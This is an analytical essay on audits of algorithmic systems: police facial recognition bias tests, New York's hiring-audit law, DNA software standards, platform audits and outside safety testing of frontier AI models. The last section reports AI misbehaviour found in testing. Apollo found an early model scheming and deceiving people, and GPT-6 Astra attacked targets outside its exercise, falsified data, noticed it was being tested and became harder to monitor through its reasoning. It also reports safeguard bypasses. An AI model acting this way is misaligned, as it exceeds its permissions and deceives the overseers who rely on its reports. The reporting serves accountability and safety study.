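In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal faulted South Wales Police for never having checked its software for bias. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, later tested the NEC software that South Wales Police and the Met both used for bias. The project began with Home Office funding that the Met won in August 2021 (National Physical Laboratory, 2023). In summer 2022, paid extras and police cadets walked through the crowds at four police deployments in London and one in Cardiff. South Wales Police resumed using live facial recognition in 2023, after the results came out.

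The software gives each comparison of two faces a similarity score and raises an alert only if the score reaches a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more people on the watchlist. The laboratory's results indicated that false alerts were fairly even across groups at a threshold of 0.6 or above. The test was the kind of reasonable step the court had asked for, and South Wales Police could cite a number from it.

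Essex Police, which covers a county east of London, began regular use of live facial recognition in August 2024 with software from Corsight, an Israeli company. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the force wrote in an early assessment that it would set the threshold at 0.6 or above for the sake of equal treatment, but that this figure came from the test of NEC's software. Scores from two different programs aren't on the same scale, so the test gave no reason to think 0.6 would be a fair setting for Corsight's.

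Big Brother Watch obtained Essex Police's assessment, and experts criticized it in May 2025. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that NIST held no information to support the accuracy figures Corsight had supplied. In the force's updated *Equality impact assessment*, Jennings (2026) accepts that a threshold applies only to the software it was tested on, but still presents Corsight's NIST figures as evidence of low bias.

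### Two studies of the Essex system

By the time of this criticism, Essex Police had commissioned two studies of its own software, one from the University of Cambridge and one from the National Physical Laboratory. The Cambridge researchers paid 188 actors to walk past working police vans in Chelmsford in February 2025. In the laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), testers ran the software on the footage from 2022. They added the participants' photographs to about 180,000 custody pictures, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White people.

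| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 188 actors | 401 extras and police cadets |
| Conditions | Live vans in Chelmsford | Recorded video from London and Cardiff |
| Hit rate at Essex's threshold of 55 | 50.7% | 89% |
| Difference between Black and White people's hit rates | About 10 points, statistically significant | About 3 points, not significant |
| False alerts | 6, of which 4 involved Black people | 7 at threshold 55, from 3 people |

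The Cambridge researchers found the reverse of the bias in Gender Shades, because the software recognized Black people better than others. One of them, Matt Bland, told Wilding and Booth that an offender walking past the cameras was more likely to be identified "if you're Black". This is close to the critics' argument about accuracy, but it came from a study the police had commissioned.

In the laboratory's test, the software recognized 94% of Black men and 86% of White men at a threshold of 55. If we compare only those two groups, the gap is about three times its standard error, which many researchers would call significant. The laboratory instead compared all six combinations of ethnicity and gender at once, which avoids picking out the most extreme pair after seeing the results. On that test, chance alone would produce differences this large about 15% of the time, so the differences were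 "not significant". Part of the gap may also have arisen because more Black participants attended on the day when the cameras worked best.

The seven false alerts are even harder to interpret because there were so few. Judging by the National Physical Laboratory's rates for each group, about five of them apparently came from one Black woman, whom the software wrongly matched on roughly half of her walks. One person is too few for a statistical test to support a general conclusion, but for her the system would be very inaccurate, at least with such a large watchlist.

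In the Cambridge study, four of the six people whom the software misidentified were Black. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* quotes the researchers as saying that Black people accounted for only 536 of 2,251 observations, so the imbalance was "unlikely to be due to chance alone", though "suggestive rather than conclusive". If the errors were independent and unrelated to race, the chance of four or more of the six involving Black people would be about 3%. But the same actors walked past repeatedly, so the errors may not have been independent.

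### The pause and the return

Essex Police stopped using its cameras on August 26, 2025. A spokesperson later said the Cambridge findings had prompted the pause. Jennings, the officer who authorizes deployments, also links the pause to three false alerts in the preceding nine days. The public found out only in March 2026, when the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, published an audit of the force.

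The false alerts show how unreliable a repair can be. After a false alert in October 2024, the force traced the problem to a low-quality watchlist picture, and the supplier changed the software to reject such pictures. Yet the first of the three alerts in August 2025 came from another tiny picture that, as Jennings acknowledges, the system should have rejected. The third alert came from a large picture, a side view of a missing child, and had a similarity score of 75, far above the threshold. The person officers stopped looked very similar to the child.

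During the pause, the force and its supplier raised the minimum size for faces in watchlist pictures and on camera. Corsight also changed its algorithm and said this had reduced the difference in hit rates. The force consulted its ethics committee, which told it not to favor one study over the other. It also consulted Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, who advised against a threshold below 50 in normal use. He also advised against one above 55, because the police would miss too many offenders.

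In May 2026, Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* said that the two studies and the other work gave the force "reassurance" that the system could run "safely, lawfully and equitably" at some settings. The force chose a threshold of 55, the same as before the pause.

Parts of this document are more favorable than the studies. It says neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification, which is hard to reconcile with what the Cambridge researchers wrote about the four Black participants. It says both studies showed a high level of performance, but doesn't mention that the software missed about half of the watchlisted people in Chelmsford. It reports the supplier's improvements but no new test of them. The discussion had narrowed to whether the cameras were fair, and the document also leaves out that, according to Big Brother Watch, the Cambridge researchers found the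 cameras had no noticeable effect on crime.

An official summary of the laboratory's study, Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, has a similar gap. It lists the three thresholds the laboratory examined (63, 55 and 50) but gives conclusions for only the first two. At 50, the laboratory had judged the system "not equitable" with a watchlist of 18,000, because the false alert rate for Black women was too high.

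Still, the force's confidence in its settings is defensible. Its watchlists have averaged about 2,000 people, and the laboratory considered the system equitable even at a setting of 50 with a list of 1,800. The force also did much more than many organizations do after an adverse finding. It paused for more than seven months, published both studies and now reviews its alerts by age, gender and ethnicity every quarter.

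Deployments resumed in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* relays a company announcement that the cameras had since scanned 353,000 faces without a false match. Before the pause, the force had recorded four false alerts in about 2.6 million faces, or one in every 650,000. At that rate, 353,000 faces would produce about half a false alert on average, so there would probably have been none even if the repairs had achieved nothing.

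It is too early to say whether the system in Essex has become entrenched, since that depends partly on whether the force uses it more than before. Its legal position is probably stronger, though. In 2025, critics could say that the force had relied on tests of other software. Now they have to argue about how to interpret two studies of the software it uses, which is harder to do in court.

### A repair that the police reversed

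In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 50 to 55 made the Essex police system treat people more equally and reduced its hit rate only from 92% to 89%. A similar fix to the Police National Database reduced the hit rate much more.

Officers use the database to search custody photographs for a suspect's face. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the National Physical Laboratory had found the search software more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias.

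The higher threshold lasted about a month. The Guardian and Liberty Investigates reported in December 2025 that the council reversed its decision after forces complained of losing investigative leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches must have been wrong, so that drop overstates how many correct identifications the police lost. But the police preferred more leads to fewer errors, and the public didn't know they had made that choice.

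The Home Office says that manual safeguards were in place before the finding and reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person. It has also bought a new algorithm, which it says the police can use "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". The old software also had a much less biased setting, but police forces rejected that setting. The new software will be an improvement only if its fair settings produce enough leads that the police are willing to use them.

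The repair may also leave the police with a larger system. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) describes another laboratory test, this one of an algorithm made by the company Idemia that the government intends to use in a new national facial matching service. The finding of bias didn't necessarily cause this plan, but the new service will start with a favorable test that the old one lacked.

This case is a better example of criticism failing than of criticism legitimizing a deployment. The police kept the finding quiet for more than a year, so it brought them no public credit in that time, and it didn't restrain them for long either. The case does suggest that a deployer's response to a finding of bias depends heavily on how much less useful the repair would make the system.

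### Ten false alerts

The Met's error rate looks very different depending on the denominator. From September 2024 to September 2025, its live cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces and raised 2,077 alerts, ten of them false. The error rate was therefore about 0.0003% of faces scanned, or about 0.5% of alerts. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
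| How often did a scanned face trigger a false alert? | 10 ÷ 3,147,436 | 0.0003%, or 1 in about 315,000 |
| How often was an alert wrong? | 10 ÷ 2,077 | 0.48%, or 1 in about 208 |
| What share of false alerts involved Black people? | 8 ÷ 10 | 80% |
| How often did a Black person's face trigger a false alert? | 8 ÷ number of Black people's faces scanned | Unknown |

All of these figures are correct. The Met uses the first, which is reasonable because someone walking past the cameras may want to know the chance of a mistaken stop. But this rate will look small for almost any system, because nearly everyone who walks past is not on the watchlist and triggers no alert. National guidance suggests fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces. Even if all 2,077 of the Met's alerts had been wrong, the rate would have been about one in 1,500, and the system would still have met that standard.

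The second figure, the share of alerts that are false, matters more to an officer deciding how to approach someone after an alert. The Met's 0.48% is still good, and much better than in the early South Wales trials. The two measures can also rank police forces differently. Before its pause, Essex had one false alert per 650,000 faces, about half the Met's rate. But four of its roughly 350 alerts were false, so an alert in Essex was more than twice as likely to be wrong as one from the Met.

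The third figure is alarming, but without the fourth we can't tell how much more often the system misidentifies Black people than other people. Suppose 15% of the scanned faces belonged to Black people. A Black person's face would then have triggered a false alert about once in 59,000 scans and anyone else's about once in 1.3 million, a ratio of roughly 23 to 1. If the share was 40% because the police mostly put cameras in areas with large Black populations, the ratio would be 6 to 1. The rates would be equal only if Black people accounted for 80% of the faces.

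With only ten errors, chance could explain some of this. If the errors were independent, eight or more of the ten would involve Black people about 1% of the time with a share of 40%, and about 5% of the time with a share of 50%. A real disparity seems likely, though it need not come from the software alone. The National Physical Laboratory notes that the makeup of the watchlist also affects false alerts. A list with many Black people on it gives a Black passer-by more chances to resemble someone on it.

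Researchers could estimate the missing denominator by having observers record the apparent ethnicity of a sample of passers-by. The police can't easily get it from the cameras because the system instantly deletes unmatched faces, a practice the judges in *Bridges* favored.

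## What happens when past criticisms become the standard for the next audit?

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use hiring software to publish one particular statistic, calculated in a set way, whereas no statute specifies which error rates the Met must publish. Critics often want a rule like New York's because it still applies after the news coverage stops. But it also gives companies a fixed target, and as that target becomes more precise, it tends to leave out part of the original objection.

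### From complaint to certificate

Suppose three job applicants complain that screening software is unfair. One thinks it underrates Black women. Another has a speech impairment and did badly in a computer-scored video interview. The third doubts that online puzzles can identify good accountants. An auditor can't measure unfairness in general, so a lawmaker who wants to help the applicants has to choose something specific for the auditor to measure.

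| Step | What it looks like in hiring | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| The criticism becomes a metric | Compare how often the software advances people of each race and sex | Disability, and whether the puzzles predict good work |
| The metric becomes a threshold | Each group's rate should be at least 80% of the highest | Gaps smaller than 20%, and groups too small to measure |
| The threshold becomes a condition | The employer gets an independent audit every year | Changes between audits, and what recruiters do with the scores |
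| The condition becomes an advertisement | The vendor announces that its tool "passed" | The data, date and exclusions behind the result |

After the first step, only the first applicant's complaint is left. In New York, this narrowing was partly a political choice. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier study of the public comments on the city's rules found that industry lobbying helped keep disability, pregnancy and age out of the rules.

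Some loss is unavoidable, but a narrow measure can still expose discrimination that nobody had measured before. The police guidance after *Bridges* similarly turned the judges' complaint about vague rules into criteria that a force could satisfy.

### What New York requires

Local Law 144 applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. An employer must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

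The main statistic is the impact ratio. For software that selects applicants, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. In this invented example, a retailer's software decides who gets an interview.

| Group | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 100 | 47 | 47% | 0.94 |
| Black | 200 | 84 | 42% | 0.84 |
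| Hispanic | 250 | 95 | 38% | 0.76 |
| Native American | 10 | 3 | 30% | 0.60 |

The retailer may leave out the worst ratio, the one for Native Americans, because they are about 1% of the applicants and the rules let auditors exclude groups under 2%. The ratio for Hispanic applicants is 0.76, and federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of discriminatory effect. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the retailer can publish this result and keep using the software, although it may face trouble under other laws.

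The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the commission, writes that the question under civil rights law is whether any screening device measures what the job requires. Local Law 144 adopted the ratio without requiring auditors to examine that question, so an audit can't help the applicant who doubted that the puzzles were relevant to the job.

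For software that scores applicants, the auditor finds the median score and compares the share of each group above it. Before the law took effect, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144* that this comparison can miss bias elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio, which compares those shares, is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is one-ninth of a man's. Filippi and colleagues worked at Holistic AI, which later conducted about a fifth of the published audits.

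### Who complied, and what did the audits show?

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers they worked with found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants (Wright and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since many may not use such software, and employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. An employer is covered if it gives the software's score more weight than anything else, but may not be if it gives equal weight to an interview. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

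Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports fell below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports, and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. These results are closer than they look because a complete audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for combinations of the two. If nine in every 386 ratios were low, and the low ones were distributed at random, about 40% of complete audits would contain at least one.

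The published audits probably look better than the unpublished ones. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it, and some thought that many or even most tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. An employer has good reason to withhold a bad result, because a rejected applicant could use it in a lawsuit. The risk of lawsuits also limits how far the audits can entrench a tool, since complying with Local Law 144 does not protect an employer from federal discrimination claims.

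Missing data also makes many of the published ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose another 100 people applied to the retailer without giving their race. If all of them were Black and the software rejected them all, the ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to 0.56. If it advanced them all, the ratio would rise to 1.23. Using such bounds, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could actually be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this extreme assumption is unlikely to hold, and under a milder one the figure was 28%.

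Employers may also pool their data with other companies that use the same software, so an audit posted on one employer's website may contain little or no data from that employer. Pooling data from different jobs can hide discrimination, because software that favors men for warehouse work and women for office work may look balanced overall. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports a Stanford study that found tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. When employers have too little real data, auditors may use test data, and at least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results did not reflect how the software scores people.

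Some companies advertised the results anyway. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", though the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. The law sets no passing standard, but one auditor added its own and declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

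### Auditing the enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law in the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It had checked 32 companies' postings and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same postings. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", and the department agreed to make most of the recommended changes.

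Oversight may be getting tougher. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner early in 2026 and has made algorithmic decisions a priority. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list the automated employment tools they use. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

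Better enforcement would produce more audits, but they would use the same ratios. Federal pressure on employers may also be weakening. Local Law 144 relied partly on employers' fear that publishing a low ratio would attract a federal case, and Burrows writes that the Trump administration is attacking the part of civil rights law that such a case would be based on.

Some evidence suggests that the law reduced the use of hiring software. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some New York employers had avoided the tools altogether, even without enforcement. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. No public record shows which employers use the software, so nobody knows how common this is or whether the law has entrenched hiring software overall. The clearest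 sign of legitimation is the advertising, but only a few dozen organizations have posted audits.

### A DNA standard that asks laboratories to "consider"

In 2009 the National Academy of Sciences published a highly critical report on American forensic science that called for proper standards. One eventual result was ASB 018, a 2020 standard for testing the software that interprets mixed DNA samples. This software estimates how much better the evidence fits the theory that a suspect contributed DNA than the theory that the suspect didn't. A laboratory must run the tests before using the software on real cases.

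The five test reports that Jin and colleagues examined came from four laboratories and all concerned STRmix, a program its makers say laboratories have used in more than 690,000 cases. The researchers listed everything the standard said a laboratory "shall" do, read each requirement in the most permissive way, and looked for a passage in each report that could satisfy it. All five could count as compliant because of this generous reading, but they missed the standard's goals, which the researchers took from its text and an official factsheet.

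One of the biggest gaps concerns the analyst's estimate of how many people's DNA is in the sample. The analyst must make this estimate before running the program, and a wrong one can spoil the result. The laboratories in Maryland and Palm Beach gave the program the true number, which they knew because they had mixed the samples themselves. In New York, analysts had to estimate. They guessed too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and those mistakes caused several of the program's failures to detect a real contributor. Testing with the true number therefore leaves out a common source of error in real cases.

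The standard allows this because it has separate requirements to "address" accuracy and to "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate. A laboratory can meet both without ever measuring how accurate the program is when analysts' estimates are wrong. The standard also calls for "sufficient" studies without specifying how many. Maryland tested a single four-person sample to check whether repeated runs gave similar answers.

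The laboratories seldom said in advance what would count as failure. In Maryland's tests, the program wrongly pointed to people who hadn't contributed DNA as often as 1.3% of the time and missed real contributors as often as 16% of the time. The laboratory's report concluded that the program had performed "as expected". Without a stated limit, it is hard to tell what result would have been unacceptable.

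This study shows what the standard permits, but a strict inspector might reject the same reports. Three of the five reports were older than the standard, and only Maryland's claimed to comply with it. But ASB 018 recommends that laboratories review earlier tests and add to them where necessary, and none of those three laboratories had posted an update, which suggests the standard changed little. A defendant may still find it harder to challenge the software than before 2020, because a judge can treat compliance as a sign of reliability, much as the judges Edelman studied did with grievance procedures.

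### Who will audit the platforms?

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms choose and pay their own auditors. They must also assess the "systemic risks" of their services, such as harm to elections, fundamental rights or public health. These categories reflect years of criticism of social media, but they are much vaguer than an impact ratio. The act sets no method for measuring whether a recommendation algorithm harms an election, so the platform chooses one, and the auditor then has to judge whether the assessment was good enough.

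Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, examined who was likely to make these judgments. They read the act and Britain's Online Safety Act alongside companies' consultation responses and the services audit firms advertised. They warn that researchers' more ambitious ideas for auditing algorithms may not survive the "standardising grip of traditional auditors", or may get lost among subcontractors and tight deadlines. Accounting firms have established ways of checking whether a client follows a documented procedure, but finding out what an algorithm does to teenagers takes research, and the result may be uncertain.

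Later events fit at least the part of that forecast about who gets the work. X's new auditor, BDO, is an accounting firm, and so is KPMG. This alone doesn't show that the audits are shallow.

The act also gives outsiders a way to raise new criticisms. Independent researchers vetted by regulators can request a platform's data to study systemic risks, and they choose their own questions. If this works, they could find harms that the auditors' procedures miss. The British act doesn't directly create an equivalent right, though it requires the regulator to report on researchers' access to data.

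### The case for fixed criteria

Auditing without fixed criteria would probably be worse. A vendor could ask several auditors what they planned to measure and hire the one whose method would make its product look best. Employers choosing between two products would get reports on different groups, tasks and data. Even New York's weak law made some comparison possible. Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 audits because the law defines the impact ratio, and the Comptroller could identify problems because the law specifies what employers must post.

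On this view, New York's rules have too few fixed criteria. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the auditor decides how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether the audit should cover only the software or the whole hiring process.

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, make the best case for going further. They propose a "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor decides whether a system meets the requirements of a particular law or standard. It has four main features:

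- The criteria are standardized and public, so readers know what the auditor checked.
- The audit has a narrow purpose, which is to establish compliance with that law or standard.
- Auditors have recognized training and accreditation, and follow professional rules on ethics and quality.
- The auditor or the client publishes at least part of the result.

The evidence must also let an auditor say clearly whether each criterion has been met. This would rule out much of the vagueness in the DNA standard. No evidence could prove that a laboratory had failed to "consider" wrong estimates, but an auditor could easily check whether it had measured error rates using analysts' own estimates. Jin and colleagues, who cite Lam and colleagues on this point, also want better standards rather than none.

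Lam and colleagues prefer that the client run the tests and the auditor check them, because auditors who do their own testing may lack the distance to judge it impartially. They concede that direct testing may better guard against rubber-stamping. The DNA reports suggest that rubber-stamping is a serious risk. Some of them carry the copyright of the organization behind STRmix, which seems to have done part of the testing that the laboratories were responsible for.

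Lam and colleagues worked at BABL AI, which sells audits under Local Law 144 and produced about 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found. They therefore know the practical problems well, but they would also gain from a rule requiring accredited auditors. Fixed criteria can also make auditing cheaper. Another audit firm, Eticas, built software to automate New York's requirements, but *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) reports that the work exposed problems with the law's metrics and the reliability of the data.

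A criterion audit can only be as good as the law or standard behind it. Since Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, a tool with a ratio of 0.5 could presumably pass if the employer had tested and reported it properly. The same goes for the scoring software whose top 20 applicants included only two women. A good auditor might notice the problem and add a note for readers, as the proposal allows, but the employer could still advertise that its software had passed.

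## Do outside safety tests restrain the release of AI models?

New York employers pay for hiring audits because a law requires them, but the companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, mostly invite outside testers by choice, usually before release. In the documented cases, developers have mostly responded to outsiders' adverse findings by adding safeguards and releasing the model, although a serious fault found before release could in principle keep a model from the public. The clearest decisions to hold a model back followed the developers' own tests.

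### Who tests, and on what terms?

Developers publish most outside results in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, tests and safeguards. Some testers are public bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Others are private, such as Apollo Research, which looks for deception, and METR, which measures how well models work on their own.

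OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three ways outsiders assess the company's models. Some run their own tests on an early version of a model. Others review OpenAI's methods, which makes sense when they lack the computing power to run a test themselves. Subject experts, such as biologists, try the model on problems from their own work and answer surveys about how much it helped. Testers sometimes get a version with fewer safeguards, or access to the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers.

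Testers sign nondisclosure agreements. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, in money or free use of its models, although some decline. It says payment never depends on the result. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, testers may use their work for noncommercial research only if the company first approves the text in writing. The contract also treats an unreleased model's output, and anything the tester discovers by using the model, as confidential. A tester who finds a dangerous fault before release therefore can't warn the public without the developer's permission.

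One excerpt relaxes the secrecy requirement for research on a version that the company has released to the public. If the company cancels the model, this exception doesn't apply, and the findings can stay secret for two years, or longer if they count as trade secrets. System cards describe released models, so an outside test that led a company to cancel a model might leave no public trace. This makes it hard to count how often outside tests stop a release.

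METR disclosed in its report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. No other report on METR's website required such approval. Readers can't tell what the report would have contained without this review, though the requirement doesn't mean OpenAI changed the findings.

Outside testers get widely varying amounts of time. Before releasing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside testers access to successive versions over several months, according to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra in 2026. The two exercises had different aims, so the difference doesn't prove that testing periods have shrunk in general, but three days is very short for a study of whether a model deceives people.

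The developer then decides whether to release the model. For GPT-6 Astra, staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, a safety advisory group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient for launch. The outside testers had no vote. American bills that would let the government block a dangerous model are not yet law.

### From the tester's report to the system card

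On the day it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card that Apollo had tested an early version and advised against releasing it, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived people so often. Anthropic thought much of this behavior came from the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions, and it trained the model further. It wrote that its own tests made it confident it had fixed the problem, but that it had not rerun Apollo's assessments on the final model.

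Apollo's advice concerned a version that Anthropic didn't sell, and Anthropic changed the model, so in that sense the review worked. But Apollo could have said whether its concerns still applied, and the card included only Anthropic's opinion on that.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a similar course of events in AISI's test of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. AISI's experts needed six hours to find a general way around the safeguards against using the model for cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers in its own program had confirmed the final version blocked all the serious attacks they had verified, but AISI could not properly test that version. OpenAI released the model to the general public and reserved its most sensitive uses for vetted customers.

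Some outsiders retested the GPT-5.5 repair, but AISI, which had found the fault, did not. Their result has some value as evidence, especially if they tried new attacks as well as the known ones. It is weaker evidence than a second AISI test would be, because OpenAI chose the testers and reported the result itself. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, though it acknowledged that the new safeguards might well be robust.

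METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports came too late to affect the original release decisions. In these reports, Anthropic argues that a model is unlikely to sabotage the company's work or cause a catastrophe by acting against instructions. METR reviewed the first report, on Claude Opus 4, in October 2025, five months after the model went on sale. It agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the argument. METR's review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 appeared on March 12, 2026, weeks after that model's release, according to FoxxeLabs' *Major Safety Issues Found in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 Following Independent Review* (2026). METR had more to examine than a tester with three days' access to a model. A late review can still improve the next report, but it gives the developer no reason to delay the release.

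### The findings on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on September 3, 2026, contains unusually detailed outside criticism. It also shows how little a document's main message can reflect one of its findings.

AISI tested whether Astra would attack targets outside its assigned exercise by giving it difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often asked the user for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In a separate set of tests, AISI found no case in which Astra sabotaged AI safety research without being told to.

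It is unclear how much these attacks reveal about real use. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the setting might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. The result would be much less worrying if Astra attacked only when it had worked out that nothing was real. AISI was still running experiments on this question when OpenAI released the model. AISI noted that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before attacking real systems.

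In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But Apollo declined to treat Astra's low rates of misbehavior as substantial evidence that it was well behaved, because the testing period was short and Astra's output so often included remarks that it might be in a test. Such remarks appeared in 41% of runs at one high setting for reasoning effort.

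Suppose a model mentions a test in 41% of runs and misbehaves only in the others. The measured rate of misbehavior would then be 59% of the true rate, a real distortion but far too small to account for a drop from 36% to 0.17%. The bigger worry is that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, which would leave the size of the distortion unknown. This is harder to dismiss because OpenAI's own tests showed that Astra was much better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning.

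OpenAI opened the card with the seven points it considered most important. One was that Astra was "better aligned" than Sol, meaning that it stuck more closely to what people wanted. OpenAI's main evidence was a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks in which Astra was flagged for serious misbehavior 34 times and Sol 73 times. Another point, an unfavorable one, was that outsiders and staff would find it harder to detect misbehavior by reading Astra's reasoning. The seven points did not include AISI's attack results, which appear much further down in a passage that lists the findings and their limitations but no specific change in response. OpenAI did add a system that watches Astra for misaligned behavior in most of its products, which would cover some of the same risk.

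Critics found the overall message too favorable. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the card, disputes several of the card's claims, including the claim that some of Astra's apparently better behavior is good news rather than a warning sign. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the card to add that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The company didn't say whether criticism had prompted the change. Apollo had already said something similar about its own results.

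Outsiders also tested Astra's safeguards. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that the safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio wanted refused, up from 66.2% for Sol, but the share of harmless requests they allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. Four private companies searched for ways around the safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a significant one. OpenAI also searched and found some new ways to get help with cyberattacks, which it then worked to block. Its staff could read the model's reasoning and the internal safety policies, whereas the four companies had only partial access. That limited access may explain the companies' results as much as the strength of the safeguards does.

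### Releases that developers withheld or narrowed

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave them access so that they could secure their own software. Outside opinion on the size of the leap came later. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had made a real jump, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

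That same month Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction on this level of capability therefore lasted about two months for most purposes and remained for the riskiest ones.

Transformer judged GPT-5.5 to be almost as capable as Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack, yet OpenAI released it to the public with safeguards in the same month that Anthropic withheld Mythos. AISI's finding about those safeguards didn't change OpenAI's decision to release the model. The two companies could make opposite choices because nobody outside them had the authority to decide.

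Holding a model back can also make it look more impressive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Mythos by saying that "fear-based marketing" was probably the most effective way to justify leaving AI in the hands of a few trusted people. Altman runs a competitor, so his judgment is hardly neutral. But central banks and intelligence agencies outside the United States soon worried about being left out, which suggests that the restriction did not reduce demand.

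OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August after concluding from internal evaluations that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the company's highest level of cyber risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also describes pausing some training for two weeks after the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and holding back some larger training runs for longer. Anthropic insisted that its safeguards were good enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

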